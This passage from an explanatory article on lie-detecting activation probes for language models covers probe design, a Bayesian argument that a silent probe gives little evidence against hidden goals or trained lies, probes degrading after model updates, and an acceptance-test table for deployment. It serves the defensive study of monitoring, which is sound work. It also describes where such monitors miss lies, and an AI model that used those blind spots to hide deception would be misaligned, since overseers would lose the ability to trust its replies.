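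EleutherAI's team suggests replacing one general lie probe with several narrow ones. Separate probes could detect whether a reply is terse, whether it is factually wrong and whether the model changed its answer partway through. Their scores could then determine which other detector to run on the reply. This fits the evidence that probes work well within particular settings, but nobody has yet shown that such a system transfers better than a single general probe. The threshold also has to be set for the whole system, because false alarms accumulate across probes. If any of five independent probes can raise an alarm and each has a false-alarm rate of 1%, the combined rate is 4.9%.

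The case against relying on a probe is strongest when people would treat the absence of a warning as proof that the model is honest. Cooney distinguishes the weak hope that lie detectors contribute some evidence to an audit from the strong hope that they support confident claims about what a model believes. An example of such a claim is that there is less than a 5% chance that the model has a particular hidden goal.

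Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is lying when it denies having such a goal. If the probe catches 73.2% of such lies with 1% false alarms and stays silent, the chance falls to

(0.2 × 0.268) / (0.2 × 0.268 + 0.8 × 0.99) = 6.3%

This is useful evidence, but it narrowly misses the 5% standard. The probe is probably much worse at detecting trained lies. With an AUROC of 0.75, it might catch only 8.5% of them at the same false-alarm rate, and the absence of an alarm would lower the chance of a lie only from 20% to 18.8%. Asking the model again would add little if the probe missed the same lie for the same reason each time.

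### After a model update

Updating a model can invalidate a probe even if the probe stays the same. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* notes that earlier research had not systematically tested whether fixed probes stay reliable after routine changes. Its results and those of other studies showed that the damage depends on what the update trained.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) lists ease of retraining as one reason why developers like small probes. Misuse probes are largely easy to retrain. Alfano and colleagues got their training activations by running recorded conversations through Beam, some of them written by other models, so the same texts and labels could train a probe for Beam's successor. Developers would still have to repeat some of the work, since the team tried 648 combinations of architecture, layer and training settings to choose its probes.

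Lie probes take more work to update because their labels depend on the model. A false answer that was a lie from the old model may be a mistake from the new one, or the new model may no longer give it. Developers have to check what the new model believes and collect new lies before they can retrain the probe or test whether the old probe still works.

Even if the weights stay the same, a new system prompt, tool or group of users can change the ordinary traffic enough to make the threshold wrong.

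### An acceptance test

The following test applies to one model in one use. Suppose a company wants to flag lies in a chat model's replies, expects one lie per thousand replies, and has enough reviewers to check 2,000 alarms per million replies.

| Step | What to do | Stop deployment if |
|---|---|---|
| Define the target | Write down what counts as a lie, and have two people label a sample independently | They often disagree, or the labels can't separate lies from honest mistakes |
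| Test new kinds of data | Keep whole kinds of lies out of training, and include long conversations and harmless look-alikes | The probe misses too many lies of any kind that matters in this use |
| Search for inversions | Measure AUROC separately for each kind, with at least 100 lies and 100 honest replies | AUROC is reliably below 0.5 for any kind that could occur, and no tested rule turns the probe off there |
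| Set the threshold | Choose it on recent ordinary traffic, then count alarms on later traffic | Alarms exceed 2,000 per million, or the probe catches too few lies at that threshold |
| Compare cheaper detectors | Give a simple text classifier, a small judge and the model's own answer about lying the same alarm budget | The probe neither catches lies that they miss nor reduces the total cost |
| Repeat after updates | Rerun every step when the weights, system prompt, tools or users change | Any step fails, or nobody has yet rerun the test |

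With 100 lies and 100 honest replies, a useless probe would have an AUROC between about 0.42 and 0.58 in 95% of samples. A score of 0.45 is therefore evidence neither that the probe is inverted nor that it works. When researchers look for inversions across many kinds of data, they should confirm any suspected inversion on new examples.

The probe with 73.2% detection and 1% false alarms would fail at the threshold step because it would raise 10,722 alarms per million messages, more than five times what the reviewers can check. The same probe could pass in an audit of 500 replies where about half are likely to be lies. It would catch about 183 lies and raise two or three false alarms if the lies resemble those in the role-playing test.
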